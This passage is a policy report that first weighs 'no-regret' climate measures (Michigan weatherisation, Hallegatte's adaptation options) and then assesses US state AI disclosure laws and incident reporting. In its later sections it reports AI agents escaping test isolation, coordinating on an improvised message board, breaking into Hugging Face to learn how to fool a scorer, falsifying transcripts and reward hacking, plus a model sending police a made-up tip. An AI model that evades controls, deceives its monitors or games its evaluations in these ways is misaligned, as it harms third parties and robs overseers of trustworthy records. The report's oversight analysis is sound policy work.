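A household that had paid for the work itself would have earned a return of −2.3% a year over 16 years. The return for society was −7.8%, even after Fowlie and colleagues counted the benefits of lower carbon emissions and cleaner air. The social return is worse partly because some of the money a household saves on its bill would have gone toward the fixed costs of pipes and power lines, which other customers then have to cover. Avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide cost about $200, at a time when the US government valued the damage from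 a ton at about $38. On these figures, the programme failed both the no-regrets test and the easier test that includes climate benefits.

Fowlie and colleagues found little evidence that households took some of the benefit of insulation as warmer rooms. Surveyors with thermometers found that weatherised homes were 0.65°F warmer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra warmth was worth less than $2 a year even on generous assumptions. The work was not unusually expensive either. Of four common improvements the researchers compared, three cost less in Michigan than in a similar programme in Wisconsin.

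They think the most likely cause of the shortfall is the computer model. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, so some of the savings it projected were from waste that had never existed. In money terms, households saved 36% of what the model projected. If every measure fell short by the same proportion, the programme would have to require about $2.80 of projected savings for each dollar spent to break even.

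Getting households to take the free improvements was also surprisingly hard. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, social security cards and the deeds to their homes, and then wait, sometimes for more than a year. The encouragement campaign cost more than $1,000 for every home it added to the programme, over a fifth of the average cost of the improvements. Engineering estimates leave out such burdens and expenses.

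The US Department of Energy evaluated the programme more favourably. It estimated that a typical retrofit brings nearly $5,000 of benefits from fewer deaths, which alone would cover the upfront cost. Fowlie and colleagues object that the department used a series of assumptions to estimate deaths from survey answers about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. They add that it ignored the harm to health from the higher radon and formaldehyde levels found in weatherised homes. These are good reasons to distrust the $5,000 figure, but they don't prove that the health benefit is zero.

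These results come from one programme in one state, so they don't show that energy efficiency never pays. The experiment measured bundles of improvements, in homes where most occupants had to be persuaded to take part, and some of the improvements may have been good value on their own. But Fowlie and colleagues also cite research by Allcott and Greenstone on a Wisconsin programme, where gas savings were only 29% of what the engineers' model predicted. They are sceptical of the many evaluations with more favourable findings, because utilities and others with a stake in the outcome often commissioned them, and many lacked a proper comparison group.

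### From cutting emissions to coping with the climate

The IPCC's definition doesn't work well for adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change. The whole purpose of a sea wall is protection from the climate, so leaving that benefit out would make little sense. Adaptation planners instead ask whether a measure would be worthwhile in the present climate and in each of the climates that might follow.

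Definitions differ on how many possible future climates a no-regret measure must work in. In Forced Migration Review's *No regrets*, a measure qualifies if it brings benefits however the predicted impacts turn out, even if they never occur. Some development researchers require net benefits to society under all future climate scenarios. The economist Stéphane Hallegatte uses a less strict definition in his 2010 slides, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*. A measure must bring benefits without climate change and in most climate scenarios, so it could fail in a few extreme ones and still qualify.

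Hallegatte's reason for wanting measures that suit many climates is that buildings and infrastructure last a long time. A water system may last 200 years, and forecasts differ widely over much shorter periods. Depending on the model, Paris could end up with a climate like that of Bordeaux or like that of Córdoba in southern Spain. An architect can design a building for either climate without much trouble, but it is harder to design one that is comfortable in both. Hallegatte therefore recommends five kinds of option, which he also set out in the paper *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008):

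- No-regret measures, such as most work to reduce the risk of disasters, and better building standards.
- Reversible measures, such as stricter limits on where people can build. A city can open up land later more easily than it can remove a neighbourhood.
- Safety margins, where a little extra capacity is cheap to add at the start. Hallegatte's example is Copenhagen's drains.
- "Soft" measures, which rely on institutions and finance instead of construction. They include early warning, evacuation plans and insurance.
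- Shorter time horizons, such as cheaper houses with shorter lives in places exposed to hurricanes.

There is a clear case for calling early warning no-regret as well as soft. It helps people in today's storms, and forecasters can adjust it as the weather changes, whereas a dike that proves too low has to be rebuilt. But a warning protects only people who receive it and have somewhere to go, and it does little to protect their houses.

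The other options can involve considerable regret. Hallegatte compares two strategies for Paris between 2010 and 2025, when he assumes better climate forecasts will arrive. The city could spend those years changing its layout, retrofitting buildings and raising standards, or it could only provide air conditioning for vulnerable people. If the climate becomes like Bordeaux's, the first strategy leaves very small impacts in 2050, but some of the investment will have been unnecessary. If it becomes like Córdoba's, the second strategy leaves the city with air conditioning everywhere, high energy costs and expensive retrofitting still to do. Neither strategy is best in both climates, so neither is no-regret in the decision-theoretic sense.

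### When protection against today's weather is not enough

A measure can be well worth its cost in today's climate but fail badly in a worse one. Hallegatte's estimates for Copenhagen assume 180 cm flood defences across the whole city. At the current sea level, average flood losses are about €0.25 million a year. If the sea rises by 50 cm and the defences stay the same height, losses increase to about €316 million a year. The city would need defences about 233 cm high to bring losses back down.

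Building the 180 cm defences would still have been sensible, since losses would be even higher without them. But a city that has built them may do nothing more. Good protection against ordinary floods may even encourage people to build on low ground, putting more of them at risk when a larger flood comes. *Forced Migration Review* notes that most analyses of successful adaptation propose marginal changes rather than fundamental changes in where people live and how places develop. Marginal changes are easier to justify under every forecast, but they won't be enough for a town that the sea is going to cover.

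Adaptation can also do harm or waste money, which planners call maladaptation. A government might build a sea wall for a four-metre rise that never happens. Air conditioning protects people from heat but uses a lot of energy, and producing it may add to emissions. Hallegatte treats such side effects as essential to the decision and suggests looking for measures that help with adaptation and also cut emissions.

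Hallegatte gives better building standards as an example of a no-regret measure, but even these have drawbacks for some people. In Paris, he expects stricter standards to cut energy use and make heat waves less dangerous, but also to raise construction costs and rents and make homes smaller. People on modest incomes would find it harder to afford housing. More parks would make the city cooler and more pleasant, but would also raise land prices. Poorer residents can therefore have good reason to regret a measure that benefits the city as a whole, unless somebody compensates them.

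In Mumbai, it is again unclear why people haven't taken measures that look worthwhile. Hallegatte's flood estimates suggest that adaptation could reduce the direct losses from a once-in-a-century flood to below their current level, and he considers many of the available options no-regret. He suggests that a shortage of capital, divided institutions, or the weak political position of the poor may be why they haven't been adopted. About half of Mumbai's 18 million people live in slums, often without legal title to the land. Improving drainage there requires deciding whose homes have to move and who has the authority to move them, which can't be determined from a cost-benefit ratio.

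By the middle of this decade most governments had plans for adapting to climate change, but governments had put up only a small part of the money needed. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) counted 172 of 197 countries with a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy in 2025, though 36 countries' plans needed urgent updating. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimates that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year by 2035. International public finance for adaptation in those countries was $26 billion in 2023, down from $28 billion the year before. These figures cover every kind of adaptation, so they don't show how much no-regret work remains undone, and spending is a poor guide to how much damage the work prevents.

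### Did "no regrets" postpone costlier action?

Environmental groups suspected early on that the Bush administration was using caution as an excuse. In 1990 Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club accused it of caring more about polluters' profits than about global warming. When the administration presented its climate strategy in February 1991, it promised cleaner air, energy savings and restored forests as well as action on warming. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming* reported that critics saw the attention to greenhouse gases already covered by international agreements as an attempt to distract from carbon dioxide. *All Our Yesterdays* files Baker's speech under "predatory delay" and recalls that Bush later threatened to skip the 1992 Rio summit if the climate treaty set targets and timetables for wealthy countries.

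This charge clearly has some merit, since the administration offered no-regrets measures while it resisted binding limits. It is harder to show that the idea caused the delay. The administration opposed targets largely because it expected them to hurt the economy, and businesses were pressing it to do so. It would probably have refused them whatever it called its policy. It was also willing to regulate other pollution. In November 1990, The Christian Science Monitor's *Too Cool on Warming* praised its work on that year's Clean Air Act and asked why it wouldn't cooperate on carbon dioxide, and officials answered that they didn't know enough about the greenhouse effect to justify a cap. The no-regrets slogan may mainly have helped the administration present its refusal to accept limits as a programme of action.

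Defenders of no-regrets measures could argue that the savings help pay for costlier action, and that early cuts give governments more time to learn about the risks and develop technology. The IPCC made both points in 1995, though it also reported that economists disagreed about how expensive delay would be. But this defence holds only if governments then take the costlier action. The IPCC expected that in developing countries the cheap opportunities, even if fully used, would probably not offset the growth in emissions.

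The climate record therefore supports using no-regret measures as a starting point, but gives little support for treating them as a complete policy. Before the work began, the Michigan auditors' model gave them good grounds to call each improvement worthwhile. The energy data later showed that they were wrong on average. If a measure does pay for itself, that is reason enough to adopt it, but governments still have to work out how much of the danger remains and what they are willing to pay to reduce it.

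## What developer disclosure laws reveal about each risk

Disclosure by AI companies is the first of the five usual candidates for a no-regret measure, and three US states have made it law. California's act took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Whether these laws help under every threat model depends on what companies must write about each risk and who can read it.

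### From the training run to the penalty

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion starts training such a model. It must publish a frontier AI framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its handling of risks from models used inside the company. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must comply with the framework once it is written.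 If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

For the next six months the company uses the model only internally, perhaps to write code for its successor, and doesn't have to publish anything about the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

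When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report with basic information such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. Companies already publish technical documents called system cards with their new models, and a system card that contains this information satisfies the law.

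The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of this company's annual revenue. The act also forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers.

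The framework and the transparency report are public, but only officials with a specific need to know can read the internal-use summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services must review companies' reports of serious incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to review the summaries. The office's yearly public report covers only incidents. A worrying summary could therefore go unreviewed without anyone breaking the law.

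### How the other laws differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's text. The two states' framework and transparency-report requirements are very close, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but New York's law requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's lacks. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements without new legislation, which could matter more than any difference in the original wording.

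Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same pattern and adds mandatory third-party audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require such audits for large AI developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Ownership filings in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
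| Who receives confidential summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Names of major owners | Not required | Sent to the state | Sent to the state |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

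None of the three laws requires the agency to employ anyone who could tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. But New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, which gives their agencies a way to fund specialists.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, may give officials much more information than California's law does, but give the public less. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They always have to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

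### What a reader could learn about each risk

The three state laws share a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Companies may write about other dangers, but these laws don't require them to.

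**Biological misuse** fits the definition well. A reader should be able to find out what level of ability a company would consider dangerous, whether the new model reached it, what safeguards the company then applied, and whether outsiders took part in the assessment. It is harder to find out whether the assessment was any good, because a company can redact details to protect public safety, and would be right to redact any that would help someone build a weapon.

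The state laws cover **cyber misuse** surprisingly poorly. If criminals use a model to write malware but direct the attack themselves, the clause on models acting without human oversight doesn't apply, and the clause on expert-level help covers only the four listed kinds of weapons. A company could probably leave such attacks out of its framework without breaking these laws. The EU code's cyber offence category has neither restriction. Companies test for human-directed hacking anyway, so readers often get this information even though the states don't require it.

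**Misalignment** falls under the clause about evading control, and each framework must address models that circumvent oversight. A company that tests for deception under its framework has to summarise the results when it releases the model. But the company chooses the tests, and if a model deceives its evaluators well enough, the company will publish a reassuring summary and believe it. The laws also don't require the evidence a specialist would most want, such as examples of the model's behaviour or a count of how often it acted without instructions.

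**Accidents** mostly fall outside the definition. The power-grid blackout described earlier would probably not count, even if hundreds of people died, because the AI agent responsible didn't help with a weapon, commit one of the listed crimes or evade anyone's control.

The laws only partly cover **security failures**. A company must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, but it can redact anything whose publication would weaken that protection. A reader may learn that the company restricts access to the weights, but not how many people have access.

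**Races between developers** get no section of their own, but readers can infer something about them from changes to the frameworks. If a company loosens a safeguard and cites competition, its rivals and the public will know within 30 days. This might shame the company or prompt its rivals to loosen their own safeguards. The documents reveal much less about how far ahead each company's unreleased models are, which a nervous competitor or foreign government would most like to know.

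### Models that never leave the company

These laws require a company to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available for outsiders to use. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count. Requiring a report only at that point leaves a serious gap for someone worried about misaligned systems, because a model can do damage before its release, especially if the company uses it to build the next one.

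The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not a model that misbehaved entirely within its developer's own network.

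The most damaging details about OpenAI's internal practice came from other sources. State attorneys general (2026), in an August letter to the company, quoted reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. They also quoted an account, based on four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. Regulators might have learned of both problems months earlier from a good internal-use summary. The attorneys general said OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, citing consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

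The rule requiring confidential summaries is also weakly worded. A company must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its framework has to describe how it assesses that risk, so it can't ignore the subject. But if the framework promises only one brief assessment a year, the state will receive only one summary a year.

### Who can direct the most capable systems

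Disclosure laws don't require companies to list who can use their best model without its usual restrictions, which is the largest omission for people who worry about power concentration. A chief executive could have engineers build a private version that follows his orders and hides its work from the board, then use it to find compromising material on legislators or plan a takeover of a rival.

The public framework would describe only the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the framework. The transparency report would cover the version of the model that customers use. The internal-use summary would cover catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, but a model that obeys the chief executive is arguably not doing that. The harm might also build up over years, without any single incident that killed 50 people or destroyed $1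 billion of property.

New York and Illinois require large developers to tell the state who owns them, which is more useful. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, including people who held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. But owning shares in a company is not the same as controlling its model. The chief executive in the example might own only 2% of the company, and a founder with 10% of a publicly traded company's shares might control it through special voting rights. None of the three state laws requires companies to disclose who has access to their most powerful capabilities, as CSET proposes.

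Government use is even less visible. All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. There are ordinary reasons for this, since a state can't regulate the armed forces and some military work has to be secret. But anyone who fears that a president will use AI to escape normal checks will learn almost nothing from these documents about the uses that matter most. Limiting the exclusion to lawful activity isn't very reassuring either if the fear is that the people in power will change the law.

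### OpenAI's disputed system card

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes what the company had published and how critics used it.

Readers worried about misuse learned that OpenAI thought the model might be able to help cause significant cyber harm. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying risks.

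The documents were more confusing about misalignment. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that a model with high cyber risk needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

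OpenAI also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. But it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the relevant documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

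SB 53 worked here to the extent that outsiders could compare what the company had promised with what it said it had done. They could not settle the argument, because it depended on tests and expert judgements they could not check. The law's good-faith exemption may not settle it either, because it covers misleading statements, and failing to follow one's own framework is a separate violation. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

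The remaining risks hardly came up. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish how its staff had used the model before release, or who could use it without safeguards. Critics had no published promise on those subjects to compare with the company's conduct.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor might have settled part of that dispute by looking at the records. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the disclosure rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

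The auditor's report must explain any material deviation from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and describe the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy, and if officials ask for the report, the company may still redact what it shows them. The auditor may therefore know more than the government about an alarming finding.

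Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is an improvement, but the audit concerns compliance, and a company can comply with a bad framework. If the framework says the company will test for biological danger with an easy questionnaire, the auditor can confirm that the company gave the model that questionnaire. Auditors would also have little reason to look for the chief executive's private model unless that model violated the framework.

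The federal bill described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would go further by having licensed organisations judge whether the largest developers' safeguards achieved an acceptable level of risk reduction. This is closer to what most people would want from an audit, but much harder to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different federal blueprint because its audits and comparable transparency reports depend on methods that don't yet exist.

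The lack of common methods already weakens the state laws. The California Legislature found that companies' voluntary reports were not consistently good enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law it passed lets each company define its own thresholds. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which will make results easier to collect but not easier to compare when some tests are harder than others.

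### What an employee can report

Employees can reveal things that a company never wrote down. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the disclosure rules. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director whom the employee has accused doesn't get that briefing.

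Employees who qualify have fairly strong legal protection. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their legal fees.

The main limit of the whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone on a safety team, but it may not include the engineer who built the chief executive's private model, and it doesn't mention contractors. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. They are less protected if they report something dangerous that breaks no rule, which is likely to happen often in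 a field with few rules.

SB 53's whistleblower section also protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own reports. Illinois adds its equivalent agency to the list. Both laws have an anonymous channel with the same monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's as an advance on California. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so it relies more on what companies choose to write.

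### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from other industries, where researchers can measure the results. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines a US rule that required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records elsewhere, so the rule mainly brought them to the attention of new readers, especially investors.

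Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by registered companies with mines whose owners were exempt from the rule. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies changed how they ran the mines and didn't just rewrite their reports. The fall in citations is especially useful evidence because government inspectors issue them, so a mine can't reduce them simply by reporting fewer injuries.

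This is encouraging for AI disclosure, but mines are an easier case. An injury means roughly the same thing at two mines, and inspectors visit whether or not the owner wants them to, whereas an AI company writes its own tests and summarises its own results. Mines also have accidents often enough for investors to notice a trend, while AI disclosure laws concern disasters that may never have happened before. The study gives good reason to expect companies to respond when outsiders can compare their records, but less reason when each company reports in its own terms.

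### Trade secrets, paperwork and not looking

Companies' most obvious objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so all three state laws allow redactions. A company must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. Readers still have to trust the company's judgement about what to remove, at least until an auditor sees the full text.

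The objection about paperwork is weak for the largest companies, because they already publish frameworks and system cards and the laws let them use those documents. The three acts share most of their wording, so one framework can cover all of them. Audits will cost more, which could matter to a company just over the $500 million threshold, but the burden is still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

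A more serious objection is that the laws may discourage companies from looking for danger. Suppose one company promises to test every model for deception each month, while another promises "appropriate evaluations". If the first misses a month, it has broken its framework and faces a penalty. The second can hardly break its promise, and its reports will look cleaner because it has fewer bad results to summarise. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can basically choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. A company that learns from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might reasonably conclude that it should write a vaguer plan.

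Frameworks have to cover all ten topics, so a company can't skip misalignment or internal use completely. New York requires detail, which gives its Attorney General a basis for challenging an empty promise, and its regulator could ask for more detail. A company that weakens its framework has to do so in public. Customers and investors may also prefer a company that can show what it tested. These pressures probably help, but they work better for released models than for internal ones, where the public can't see the results and the company decides what to assess. A company would have much less incentive to avoid looking for problems if somebody else ran the tests.

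## Whether incident reports can give early warning of misalignment

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong, so a government can learn from them about dangers that developers never thought to test for. Supporters hope that small failures will come before large ones. If AI systems are going to act against their developers' wishes, some will probably do so clumsily and harmlessly at first, and an agency that hears about those cases could give early warning.

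### From an event to a response

Incident reporting gives early warning only if an event occurs, somebody notices it, it meets the legal definition of an incident, and the company reports it. An agency then has to understand the report, and other people have to change what they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents cause 40 precursors a year, meaning events that do little harm themselves but show that a more serious failure has become likelier. Developers notice half of them. Only 5% of the noticed events meet the legal definition, and companies report 80% of those. The government receives

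40 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.8 reports a year

If the definition covered 50% of the noticed events, the government would receive 8. Improving either of the other steps would help much less. The figure would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 if developers noticed every precursor, and to 1.0 if companies reported every qualifying incident.

The wider definition also lets officials see a trend. Under the narrow one, a year has about a 45% chance of passing with no reports, assuming the events are independent. If the number of precursors doubled, the expected number of reports per year would rise from 0.8 to 1.6, which nobody could tell apart from chance. Under the wide definition it would rise from 8 to 16, which officials should notice.

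The last two steps reduce both figures. If officials understood half the reports and somebody acted on half of those, reports under the wide definition would lead to two useful changes a year, and those under the narrow one would lead to one every five years.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, run as agents, could exploit security flaws. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. They obtained passwords and other credentials, read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

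Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, without saying whose. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its own network, and its staff traced this to the same kind of evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Each company held part of the evidence, and Hugging Face's announcement helped them put it together. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and one day after it made the connection.

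OpenAI was therefore quick to disclose once it knew, but it had missed several earlier warnings:

- From 12 May, agents in training left one another messages on a shared software service, which became an improvised message board.
- Around 26 May, when some agents reached the internet, an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
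- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that an intruder had gained an administrator's control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests restarted on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The staff who responded in July did what a security team normally does after a break-in, but they had no procedure for asking why the agents kept trying.

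The early events were especially important because some happened during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that models had sometimes received a reward after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, which can teach them to do it again. The agents that set up the July message board had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was running. Missing an early incident can therefore make the next one more likely.

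### Why the law arguably did not require a report

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
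4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach under any of these. The breach injured nobody and fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, so only the fourth kind could apply, and that requires all its conditions to be met.

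Arnold and Llerena think the condition about evaluations is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability on set tasks and apparently never intended it to provoke an attack on a real company. Deception is harder to establish. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but perhaps they were only using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties the laws are meant to prevent.

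A different lawyer could argue that when hundreds of agents break into a well-defended company without instructions, a much worse attack has plainly become more likely. A cautious company would probably report the event anyway, but the law's ambiguity lets a less cautious one say nothing. Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is also circular. A company has to work out whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous it was before it knows whether to report, but reports are meant to help people answer those questions.

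Even a mandatory report might not have contained much. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. A report with only those details would leave out how hard the test environment was to escape, what the company had told the agents to do, and whether staff had seen anything similar before, which turned out to be the most alarming part of the incident.

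The public can't yet see how well California's reporting rule works. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, and it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

### What the August inquiries added

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

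Wijk and colleagues' most useful finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to generate the test's answers within hours, without any help from Hugging Face, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Many were also working on tasks that turned out to be impossible. In July, most people thought the agents had broken in to steal the answers. A developer who knew only that version might respond by hiding the answers better, which would have done little good here.

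The researchers also found that agents tried to falsify the record of what they did. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they saw were small tests. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

This evidence bears on the legal question that Arnold and Llerena couldn't settle in July. Agents that tamper with their own transcripts are interfering with records their developer relies on, which looks like deception, although most of the tampering was aimed at a scorer. But the finding came out on 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. California requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that waited for this sort of evidence would have missed the deadline.

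The inquiry had serious limits. It excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though the researchers say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had so much material that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but they did not check OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed.

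METR wants companies to log such events routinely and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The article notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents by May 2026. In each, an agent from a major developer had deliberately acted against its user's intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or fabricating results. So misaligned behaviour, at least the visible kind, does seem to produce small failures before large ones, and often enough for a wide definition to catch many of them.

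### Longer delays

Other organisations waited much longer than Hugging Face for an explanation. OpenAI's agents also got into the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach. That figure comes from an executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

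According to Axios, Anthropic said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. TechRadar described another case, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip on 18 July that went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

A reporting deadline would not necessarily have shortened these delays. Legal deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't apply to incidents it hasn't noticed. The police tip case was clearly a failure to notice. The 84 days in the Australian case could reflect slow detection, slow notification or both, and each has a different remedy. Late notice also makes it harder for victims to investigate, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Australia could have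 been about a week from losing the evidence.

### Definitions that catch smaller events

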